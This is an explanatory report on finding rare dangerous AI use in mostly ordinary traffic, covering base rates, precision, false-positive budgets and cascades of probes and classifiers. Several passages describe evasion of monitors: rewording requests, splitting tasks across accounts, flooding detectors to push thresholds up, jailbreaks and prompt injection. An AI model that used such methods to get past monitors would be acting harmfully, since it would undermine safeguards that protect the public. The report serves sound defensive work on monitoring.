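# Detecting rare dangerous uses of AI in mostly ordinary traffic

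## Why rare harmful use is hard to find in ordinary traffic

Companies that offer large AI systems to the public also watch how people use them. Nearly all of that use is harmless, but a very small part comes from people who want help breaking into a computer network, making a weapon or running a fraud. Here, "harmful use" means only use of an AI system that helps someone cause serious harm. A company's *monitor* is everything it sets up to find such use, including automatic detectors, samples drawn for checking, and human reviewers. A *detector* is one automatic component that scores or flags traffic, and a *flag* means only that an item needs a further look.

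Harmful use is hard to find mainly because it is rare. When it is rare enough, even a detector that seldom flags harmless traffic produces far more false alarms than true ones, because there is so much harmless traffic. This problem would remain even if detectors were much better than they are. Reading conversations at random, without a detector, works worse.

### What people do with chatbots

There are too many messages to read them all. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users.

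Most of what users send is mundane. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model sort about a million messages by topic, and nearly 80% fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. OpenAI now repeats the exercise on a million messages a month. Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, health and fitness questions) made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026 and writing 21.4%. Images and other media took 8.8%, and help with programming, maths and data only 4.6%. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Data* that about another fifth sought information. Only 32.2% of requests from these accounts were work-related, down from 51.6% in July 2024.

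Claude's users lean more towards documents and code. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified 17% of conversations as producing explanations, 15% documents and reports, 11% guidance, and about a sixth code or other technical work. The ten most common tasks on Claude accounted for just 19% of use in February 2026, according to The Decoder, so a detector has to be right about many kinds of unusual but innocent requests. The mix of uses also changes, so a false-alarm rate measured on one week's traffic may not hold for the next. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

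None of these studies can show how much harmful use there is. Chatterji and colleagues left out banned accounts, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex. Someone planning a serious crime is probably more likely than the average user to have a banned account or to have opted out, so the samples underrepresent the users it is most important to detect.

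### Common violations and rare severe cases

Breaking a provider's rules is not especially rare. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude use through a tool that has Claude read conversations and group similar ones into clusters, then releases only descriptions of the clusters. Each group's sample held about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that some clusters showed violations of its usage policy. To protect privacy, the tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. It therefore shows only fairly common kinds of use, and a handful of people asking about nerve agents would not appear in the output.

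Anthropic warns against reading the clusters as measurements, even for the common violations. The tool's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and because Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there isn't much of a problem.

Published estimates of "malicious" use can be large because they cover many kinds of misuse. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions before anyone carries them out, took 8% as its realistic rate of malicious queries. That may be a fair figure for a broad category. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations will find about 80 cases, so a monitor for rule-breaking hardly needs special methods. The use of AI for intrusions, weapons and large frauds is presumably thousands of times rarer, and methods that work for the broad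 category can fail completely there.

### Six quantities

The builder of a monitor must first choose the *unit of observation*, the thing to be judged harmful or not, which may be a message, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts. This choice changes every later count and rate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 10,000. If each conversation has 20 messages and the errors are independent, about 1 harmless conversation in 500 will contain a false flag, a rate twenty times higher. Conversations can also span several topics, as Anthropic estimates roughly 10% of those on Claude.ai do, so one dangerous request can sit among many ordinary ones.

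The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all units that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful units that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless units that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged units that are harmful. It affects reviewers most directly because it measures how often a flag is worth opening.

Most detectors give each item a score, and someone has to choose the score above which an item is flagged. That threshold is the *operating point*. Lowering it catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and is useless, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

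Recall and the false-positive rate can both be estimated in a laboratory, from a collection of known harmful and known harmless examples. Precision cannot, because it depends on the base rate in real traffic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, supplies the link. Write H for "the unit is harmful" and F for "the detector flags it". Then

P(H given F) = P(F given H) × P(H) / P(F)

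A flag can come from a harmful unit or from a harmless one, so P(F) is the sum of the two routes:

P(F) = P(F given H) × P(H) + P(F given not H) × P(not H)

With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, this becomes

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Writing this in terms of odds makes it easier to work out in one's head. The odds that a flagged unit is harmful equal the odds before the flag, b / (1 − b), multiplied by r / f. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds by 90, but whether that is enough depends on the odds before the flag.

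### An illustrative service

An imaginary service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, giving a base rate of one in a million conversations. Both numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The volume is plausible compared with ChatGPT's billions of messages, but the 100 is purely an assumption.

A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous conversations and about a million of the other 99,999,900. Its precision would be 90 in 1,000,090, or 0.009%, so a reviewer would open around 11,000 flags for each true one. A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is dangerous by 90, but those odds started at one to a million, so the improvement is far from sufficient. At the 8% base rate of *PreAct-Bench*, the same detector would have a precision of 89%.

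In the table, recall is fixed at 90% and the false-positive rate is the only input that varies. The last column applies if the company can review 1,000 randomly chosen flags a day.

| False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Dangerous conversations found by 1,000 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | about 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 9 |
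| 1 in a million | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 90 (there are only 190 flags) |

Precision gets near one half only when the false-positive rate is about as small as the base rate. Recall affects precision much less. In the top row, raising recall from 90% to 100% adds ten true flags to a million false ones, and precision goes from 0.009% to 0.010%. Recall still matters, because those ten conversations may be the important ones, but improving it will still leave too many false flags for people to read through. Few single detectors are likely to have a false-positive rate of one in a million on varied traffic, which is a large part of why companies run detectors in stages.

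Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is useless for judging a detector here, because a detector that never flags anything is right about 99.9999% of conversations. The high probability that an unflagged conversation is harmless is equally uninformative, because the conversation was almost certainly harmless before the detector checked it.

If the company ignores the detector and has its staff read 1,000 conversations a day drawn at random from all traffic, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. The staff should expect to find one dangerous conversation in about 1,000 days, during which some 100,000 will have taken place. The chance of finding none in a full year is about 69%. Even the poor detector in the top row, with one find every eleven days or so, finds dangerous conversations about 90 times as often as random reading.

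Even a large research sample will probably contain no severe cases if they occur in only one in a million conversations. A sample of 250,000 conversations, like those Anthropic drew for its outside researchers, would contain 0.25 such cases on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with models' own behaviour. If an output is improbable enough, direct sampling will almost certainly estimate its frequency as zero, yet the output will still occur at the scale of public use. An empty sample does put an upper limit on how common the harm can be, but that limit is high at practical sample sizes.

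### Where the argument comes from

People who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to ignore how rare the condition is. Psychologists had described this mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, by the 1970s. The argument about monitoring comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to systems that search computer logs for break-ins, and concluded that their usefulness was limited more by how well they suppressed false alarms than by how well they recognised intrusions.

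Axelsson's calculation assumes a small hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, which together produce about 1,000,000 log records a day. It also assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms. Under those assumptions, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms drops only to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion, and Axelsson expects that no one would pay attention to them.

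The last step is the least secure part of the argument. Somebody could in principle investigate a hundred alarms a day, but Axelsson claimed that the officer would stop trying, because operators learn to ignore a device that is usually wrong. No one had run experiments on this with security staff, so he relied on research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. The claim seems plausible for human reviewers of AI traffic. It applies less obviously to an automated second reader, which does not get bored, though it makes errors of its own.

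Axelsson also acknowledged that the base rate was a guess and called for someone to measure it. He grouped the records into "events" of ten for convenience. This didn't change the base rate, but it cut the number of false alarms tenfold at any given false-alarm rate, which is another example of the unit-of-observation problem. The model also treated an intrusion as something that happens once, in one place. An intruder who uses a stolen identity for weeks leaves many traces, and a detector that could combine them would have better odds than the formula suggests. A person who returns to a chatbot day after day leaves many traces too, and a detector could combine them in the same way.

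Axelsson compared published test results with the requirement. Several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, but a few came close to meeting it, at least in the laboratory, and the paper did not argue that detection was hopeless. The illustrative service is a harder case because its base rate is one-twentieth of Axelsson's and it has a thousand times as many events a day.

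### The same arithmetic in current detectors

A common way to summarise a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUROC even when nearly all its alarms are false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for one detector of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of cases, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision fell to 0.4%. At such low rates, precision shrinks almost in proportion to the base rate, so if one case in a million were an attack, the same detector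 would raise roughly 250,000 flags for each attack it caught.

The *PreAct-Bench* standard for a good monitor has the same problem. *PreAct-Bench* counts a model as informative if it misses no more than 25% of unethical cases and reaches 70% precision at the 8% base rate. By Bayes' rule, a monitor that just meets both conditions has a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. On the illustrative service, it would raise 75 true flags and about 2.8 million false ones a day. The standard may suit the problem it was written for, but meeting it is almost no evidence that a monitor is fit for detecting rare severe misuse.

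The single false-positive rate in Bayes' rule also hides how much harmless items differ in how suspicious they look. The study of hijacked agents measured the effect of these differences by changing the mix of harmless cases while keeping the attack rate at 2%. Precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were plainly benign and 3.9% when all of them were "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. In chatbot traffic, hard negatives would include a security tester checking a client's network or a virology student revising for an exam. A detector's test set may contain too few such people, in which case its false-positive rate will look lower than the one reviewers later see in practice. This is a good reason to study false alarms as closely as true ones, as Erbacher recommends in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*.

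### Auditors, drug regulators and people who hide

Other professions have worked on versions of this problem for much longer. An auditor has to judge a ledger with millions of entries after checking perhaps a few hundred, and decide what it means if none of those was wrong. A side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000, so drug regulators have to find it after the drug goes on sale, among many reports of illnesses that the patients would have had anyway. Both fields have worked out how to sample for rare events, how to state what a sample with no cases rules out, and how to tell a real pattern from a coincidence, and much of this also applies to AI traffic.

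People who misuse an AI system may routinely hide what they are doing, so the comparison with drug safety and auditing is imperfect. A side effect does not change its symptoms because a regulator is looking for it, and although auditors meet concealment when they look for fraud, most errors in a ledger are honest. People misusing an AI system can reword a request until it gets through, spread a task over several accounts, or present it as schoolwork. Axelsson expected intruders to adapt too, because a detection product's signatures cannot stay secret once it is on the market, and the more capable attackers will vary their methods to avoid them. *The Future of Misuse Detection*, a Communications of the ACM column that looks back over four decades of misuse detection systems, adds that AI can help attackers learn and mimic legitimate behaviour. False alarms can also help attackers go unnoticed.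 Axelsson cites an old piece of security lore that the best time to get past a building's alarm is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to it going off for no reason.

The recall r in the formula can therefore change even if the detector doesn't. Recall measured on last year's attacks may not hold for new ones, and in the tests Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. It is hard to tell from the flags alone whether recall has changed. If the true flags on the illustrative service drop from 90 a day to 45, half of the dangerous users may have left, or all of them may still be there and have learned what the detector looks for.

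## Choosing what to detect and how many false alarms to accept

Even a good detector raises many false alarms for each rare case it catches, so a company has to decide which harms justify that many false alarms before it builds one. That choice also affects what the detector should read and how soon someone has to act on a flag.

### Sorting harms into tiers

Harms differ in how bad they are and whether anyone can undo them. A bank can sometimes recover a fraudulent payment, but nobody can recall stolen data. The table shows one workable way to divide harms into tiers, with a unit of observation that seems to suit each tier.

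| Tier | Can anyone undo the harm? | Unit of observation | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that could kill many people | No | Account, followed over weeks | Often weeks |
| Break-ins and destructive software | Partly | One working session of an AI agent | Seconds or minutes |
| Large frauds | Partly | Group of accounts | Days |
| Ordinary rule-breaking | Usually | Conversation | No firm deadline |

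The unit in the top row follows Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protecting models against people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected such a person to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so the account is a better unit than the message. But it provisionally left threats that need only a short exchange out of its main analysis, and acknowledged that its protection was weaker where a little guidance is enough. A monitor that judged accounts only after weeks of activity would miss people who need only a short exchange, so the top tier also needs a detector that checks single messages.

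One subject can contain several tiers. For Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Prohibited" requests, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" covers work like developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which criminals and professional security testers both do, so detection depends on who is asking and with what authority. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign" includes debugging and installing patches. Anthropic intends its detectors to block everything prohibited or high-risk. They also block much of the low-risk category as a deliberate "safety margin", because Anthropic accepts more false positives to reduce misses. The detectors don't cover fraud that involves no hacking, so a company worried about fraud needs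 a separate detector.

Severity should count only the harm that the AI adds. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could would have counted as a real gain for attackers, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

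The company must also choose between detecting attempts and detecting help that the model actually gave. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on transcripts of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. In some transcripts, the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step. Most of the monitor models still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count such flags as false positives, which makes sense if a flag stops the conversation, because the agent has already refused. But a refused request for help making a nerve agent is useful evidence for a reviewer judging an account.

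A detector can look better than it is when its recall is measured on refused and answered requests together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that every monitor it tested caught refused requests more often than answered ones. If the aim is to find harmful use, recall should be measured on requests that the model answered.

### The cost of a check and the harm it averts

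Expected value gives a simple rule for when to check an item. Let p be the probability that the item is harmful, c the cost of checking it, and L the harm averted if the check finds something. On average a check averts p × L of harm, so it is worth making when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If a check costs $10 and finding a case averts $1 million of harm, the company should check anything with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. This assumes reviewers recognise every case and always act in time. If they recognise half the cases and avert half the damage in those, the threshold rises fourfold, to 1 in 25,000. Besides the reviewer's pay, the cost should include the loss of privacy when a stranger reads a private conversation and the risk of suspending an innocent customer. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance for these reasons.

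The rule allows more false alarms than most people would expect. On the illustrative service of the previous section, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate raised about a million flags, of which 90 were true. That is about one in 11,000, nine times the break-even rate of 1 in 100,000. Reviewing all the flags would cost about $10 million a day and avert $90 million of harm. A random conversation has only a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, so a $10 check averts $1 of harm on average and does not pay for itself as a way of stopping harm.

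Precision is an average over everything flagged, but the rule applies to each item separately. Suppose the detector's 500,000 highest-scoring flags contain 88 of the 90 true ones, and the next 500,000 contain the other two. Only one in 250,000 conversations in the lower-scoring half is dangerous, which is too few to satisfy the rule. Reviewing that half would cost $5 million and avert $2 million in harm, even though reviewing all million flags would avert far more harm than it cost.

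If an automated reader costs one cent per conversation, the threshold falls to 1 in 100 million, well below the base rate. Even a random conversation would then be worth scanning, if the reader is accurate enough to find the harm.

### When nobody can price the harm

The rule works badly for catastrophes. If L is $100 billion, a $10 check is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 10 billion. No detector's scores are reliable enough to show that a conversation is safer than that, so the company would have to check every conversation, at a cost of $1 billion a day. The threshold also depends on L, which is a guess, and a guess ten times higher makes the threshold ten times lower. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said that it could not make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe or the expected damage. It instead chose the qualitative standard of identifying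 the most likely routes to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way.

A company can use parts of the rule without putting a dollar value on each harm. It can still rank flags if it can say that one tier is roughly a thousand times worse than another. It can also expose a bad policy by working out what value the policy implies. If each review costs $10, a team that opens only flags with at least a 1% chance of harm is acting as though catching a case were worth no more than $1,000. That might be right for a minor scam, but it is absurdly low for a mass-casualty weapon and suggests that the team has too few reviewers.

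For the worst tier, the most defensible approach is probably to decide how much harm the monitor may miss and then accept the resulting false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an extreme case. Anthropic thought misuse could be catastrophic, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate many legitimate users. An August 2026 update cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic checked that the new detector still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no recall figure for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the extra blocks provided.

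### Turning review capacity into a threshold

In practice a company usually runs out of reviewers long before it runs out of flags worth checking. The number of reviews it can do each day then sets a *false-positive budget*, the largest false-positive rate it can afford:

false-positive budget ≈ reviews per day / harmless units per day

With 1,000 human reviews a day for 100 million conversations, the false-alarm budget is 1 in 100,000 conversations, or slightly less after leaving room for true flags. Several tiers share this budget. If the weapons tier gets 600 of the reviews, its detectors may together send reviewers at most 6 false flags per million conversations. The budget covers only flags that reach reviewers, so a first detector may flag 1% of traffic as long as later detectors clear 999 out of every 1,000 false flags.

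The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on whether a detector judges single messages or whole conversations. At 20 messages per conversation, a budget of 1 false alarm in 100,000 conversations allows a detector that judges messages only about 1 false flag in 2 million messages. Long agent sessions are harder still because each has many opportunities for a false alert. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests detectors on 3,217 harmless sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens (word fragments).

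Setting the threshold requires no harmful examples. The company scores a large sample of harmless traffic and sets the threshold at the score that only the permitted share of items exceeds. It must then test that threshold on a fresh sample, because a threshold set above every score in the first sample cannot flag anything there. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1 in a million, the company needs about 3 million fresh harmless examples with no flags, by the rule derived in the section on random samples.

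Few published tests come close to that size. Even zero flags in the 3,217 harmless sessions would show only that the false alarm rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A company can easily collect millions of ordinary conversations, but not all of them will be harmless. At a base rate of one in a million, 3 million conversations contain about three dangerous ones, which a good detector should flag, so someone has to read the flagged conversations before counting them as false alarms.

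A threshold set on one kind of traffic may raise too many false alarms on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, after removing toxic, very long and duplicate messages. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A team that planned for 1,000 false flags a day would get 2,000 to 3,600 after a similar shift, and the error could well be larger at much stricter thresholds.

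Retraining a detector can also change its false-positive rate. When Anthropic trained a classifier on generated variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks in its test data fell from 11% to 0.53%. But false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Drift is easy to notice when harm is rare. Nearly all flags are false, so the daily number of flags divided by traffic is a good running estimate of the false-positive rate. But letting software raise the threshold automatically whenever that estimate climbs would be risky. An attacker could send thousands of suspicious but harmless requests, wait for the threshold to rise, and then send a dangerous one.

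### Why benchmark precision and F1 mislead

Many papers summarise a detector by its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Precision depends on the base rate, so F1 does too. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 because misuse is much more common in benchmarks built to study it than in real use. They instead report recall with the false-positive rate capped at 10%.

Their own test set shows how much precision and F1 score depend on the share of transcripts that are harmful. It has 582 harmful and 583 harmless transcripts of requests that an attacker may have split into innocent-looking parts. One of their monitors caught 94.3% of the harmful ones within the 10% limit on false positives. If its false-positive rate were the full 10%, its precision would be about 90% and its F1 score 0.92. A second part of the benchmark covers prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction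 reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. About two-thirds of those transcripts are harmful, so a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of 95% there. On the illustrative service, its precision would be about 1 in 106,000 and its F1 score 0.00002.

Fixing the false-positive rate removes the effect of the base rate, but it does not ensure that a benchmark result will carry over to a real service. A 10% rate would produce 10 million false flags a day on the illustrative service, 10,000 times the budget, and recall at 10% is a poor guide to recall at 1 in 100,000. The detector with the higher recall at one rate can easily have the lower recall at the other. The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the benchmark includes. Whoever chooses a detector should measure recall at the false-positive rate the company's budget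 allows, with that rate measured on harmless traffic from the service where the detector will run.

### Moving legitimate experts into a separate channel

Some false alarms come from people whose legitimate work looks just like an attack. A company can reduce these by verifying these people's identities and giving them separate access. If 10 of 100,000 daily conversations about developing exploits are harmful, the base rate is 1 in 10,000. If 90% of the legitimate users then move to a verified channel and none of the attackers do, about 10,000 conversations remain and the base rate is 1 in 1,000, a tenfold increase with no change to the detector. Blocking all the remaining exploit conversations would also disrupt only a tenth as many legitimate users as before.

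Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions on this principle. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted cybersecurity and life-science organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals with government identification can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. It is open only to organisations, which must provide evidence such as security certifications or redacted test reports. Specialized Access covers systems like power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier.

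OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced security testing by approved organisations. Approved organisations get fewer refusals only on requests for which Daybreak is switched on, which should help a monitor tell declared security work from the same customer's other activity. For biology, OpenAI offers eligible organisations a specialised model (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and invites vetted ones to use its mainline models (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

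Vetting can fail, and the consequences are worse than for an ordinary missed flag. If one of the ten attackers in the example gets verified, about one conversation in 90,000 in the verified channel is harmful. That conversation is hidden among similar requests from experts, and the channel has weaker safeguards. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considered the risks of someone winning approval dishonestly or stealing a trusted customer's access key, and judged both unlikely. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had reached the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but still had access to it. Anthropic said it was investigating.

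Stronger logins solve part of the problem. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme would need a physical security key from September 2026. But a security key does not stop a genuine expert with bad intentions. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* notes that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report included several cases of researchers attempting biology work with possible harmful uses. So verified users still need monitoring, and Anthropic requires data retention for this purpose, with some exemptions. Monitoring them is at least more manageable, because the company knows who they are and caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation by default.

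### Blocking at once or reviewing later

An automatic block needs no reviewer, so its cost falls on the user. If k is the cost of wrongly blocking someone, a block is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × k

For rare harms, a company should block a request when roughly p > k / L, where p is the chance of harm, k is the cost to the user of a wrong block, and L is the cost of the harm. If the harm would cost $1 million, the company should block at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm when a wrong block costs the user $100, and at about 1 in a million when it costs $1. Fable 5's biology detectors lower k by sending the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer.

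Immediate blocking makes most sense when one answer or action could do irreversible damage. In an example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the stolen passwords, and emails the data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 comes too late to stop the attack. They define a harm window that runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal. In their prompt-injection cases, its median length was two messages, which is too short for a human reviewer to step in. Blocking too early also has drawbacks. When requests were split up, most monitors' early flags were often for preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

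Later review suits harms that build up slowly or that only become visible across many conversations. It also allows better detectors, because offline classifiers do not have to keep up with a live conversation, as Anthropic points out. Anthropic expected that effective public jailbreaks for its protected models would be available on no more than one day in five to ten, and that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of finding a jailbreak. That may be soon enough if a weapons project needs weeks of steady help, but it is too late for a request whose answer is dangerous by itself.

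Delayed action also reveals less to the user. Someone who is blocked learns immediately which wording failed and can try another. If the company silently flags the account instead, it can watch that account and look for others like it. But waiting is defensible only while the model is giving no dangerous help, so for the worst tier a company should both block the answer and send the account for review.

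## Scanning all traffic with a sequence of detectors

Reviewers at the example service can handle about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless conversations. A single detector that accurate would probably have to be a large language model, and running one on all 100 million conversations a day could cost about as much as answering them. Companies therefore use a *cascade*, a sequence of detectors in which cheap ones check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to more expensive detectors.

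### How the stages work

The first stage scans everything, so it must use very little compute. It is often a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the lists of numbers a language model computes internally for each token it reads or writes. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

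The company can set the first threshold low, because a false flag at this stage only triggers another automatic check. The second stage is usually a language model trained or prompted to classify conversations. It reads the text of the conversations the probe flags and can consider context, such as whether a question about a toxin follows an hour of pharmacology revision.

A more capable model investigates what remains. It can reason at length, write down why a conversation looks dangerous, and check the account's other activity. People then read the conversations it could not clear.

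### Recall, false alarms and cost

The table shows one day's traffic on the illustrative service passing through three automatic stages. The recall and pass rates are invented but not far from what developers report.

| Stage | Recall | Share of harmless conversations passed on | Dangerous conversations left | Harmless conversations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | | | 100 | 99,999,900 |
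| 1. Probe | 95% | 2% | 95 | about 2,000,000 |
| 2. Language-model classifier | 90% | 1% | 85.5 | about 20,000 |
| 3. Investigating model | 95% | 1% | about 81 | about 200 |

Reviewers receive about 281 conversations, of which 29% are dangerous. They have time for 1,000, so they can read every one carefully. None of the three detectors is remarkable by itself. The second has the same recall and false-positive rate as the detector that, used alone, produced 11,000 flags for each true one.

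In general, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the recall of each stage, f₁, f₂ and f₃ the share of harmless conversations each passes on, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ the cost of running each on one conversation. Then

overall recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

overall false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × f₃

average cost per conversation ≈ c₁ + f₁ × c₂ + f₁ × f₂ × c₃

The compute formula leaves out dangerous conversations because there are too few to noticeably change the average. In the example, overall recall is 81% and the false-positive rate is 2 in a million. If the three stages use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute for each conversation they process, the average is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 units per conversation, compared with 10,000 if the investigating model ran on every conversation.

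The formulas also give the effects of a looser first stage. Suppose the probe sent 4% of harmless conversations to the next stage instead of 2%, and its recall rose to 98%. The cascade would catch 84 dangerous conversations a day instead of 81, but would use 9 units per conversation instead of 5. Reviewers would get around 400 false flags, which they could still manage. The looser stage seems worthwhile for the worst harms, since no later stage can recover a conversation that the probe has dropped.

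### When detectors share mistakes

Multiplying the stages' rates is only valid if each rate is measured on the conversations that earlier stages passed on. A team that tests its second detector on ordinary traffic will get a false positive rate that is too low, because the first detector removes most ordinary traffic and leaves a high proportion of hard negatives. If a probe flags a harmless conversation, a language model will often flag it too.

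Suppose the second stage passes on 10% of the harmless conversations it receives instead of 1%. The investigating model then gets 200,000 harmless conversations and sends 2,000 of them to the reviewers. Precision falls from 29% to about 4%. The reviewers have time for fewer than half of the flags, so if they choose at random, they will find about 39 dangerous conversations a day instead of 81. The average computation per conversation also rises from 5 units to 23.

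Overlapping mistakes do much more damage through false alarms than through misses. If the three recall figures in the table describe how each detector performs on all dangerous conversations, the cascade catches between 80% and 90% of them, depending on how the misses overlap. It catches 90% when the detectors all miss the same conversations, so overlap helps here. If the three false-positive rates describe all harmless traffic, between zero and a million false flags could reach people each day, depending on how the false alarms overlap. That overlap is therefore the most important thing to measure in a cascade, and it can't be worked out from separate test results for each detector.

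Results from Google DeepMind suggest that the overlap can be large. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) prompted the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts, but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. One of the team's probes wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts. Multiplying the two rates for ordinary prompts gives an estimate of about 2,100 false flags a day for a cascade of this probe and Flash on the illustrative service. If the harmless prompts that the probe passes on to Flash are like the difficult security questions, the number would be nearly 99,000.

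Choosing detectors that work in different ways may reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier agreed less closely than those of two language-model classifiers. But they measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so the result is stronger evidence about misses than about false alarms on harmless traffic. Operators still have to test each stage of a cascade on what the previous stage lets through.

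### Reading a model's activations

Kramár and colleagues designed their probes for prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and the difficult harmless ones. The team generated the multi-turn conversations and the very long prompts artificially, and treated a sample of ordinary traffic as harmless. When choosing thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses.

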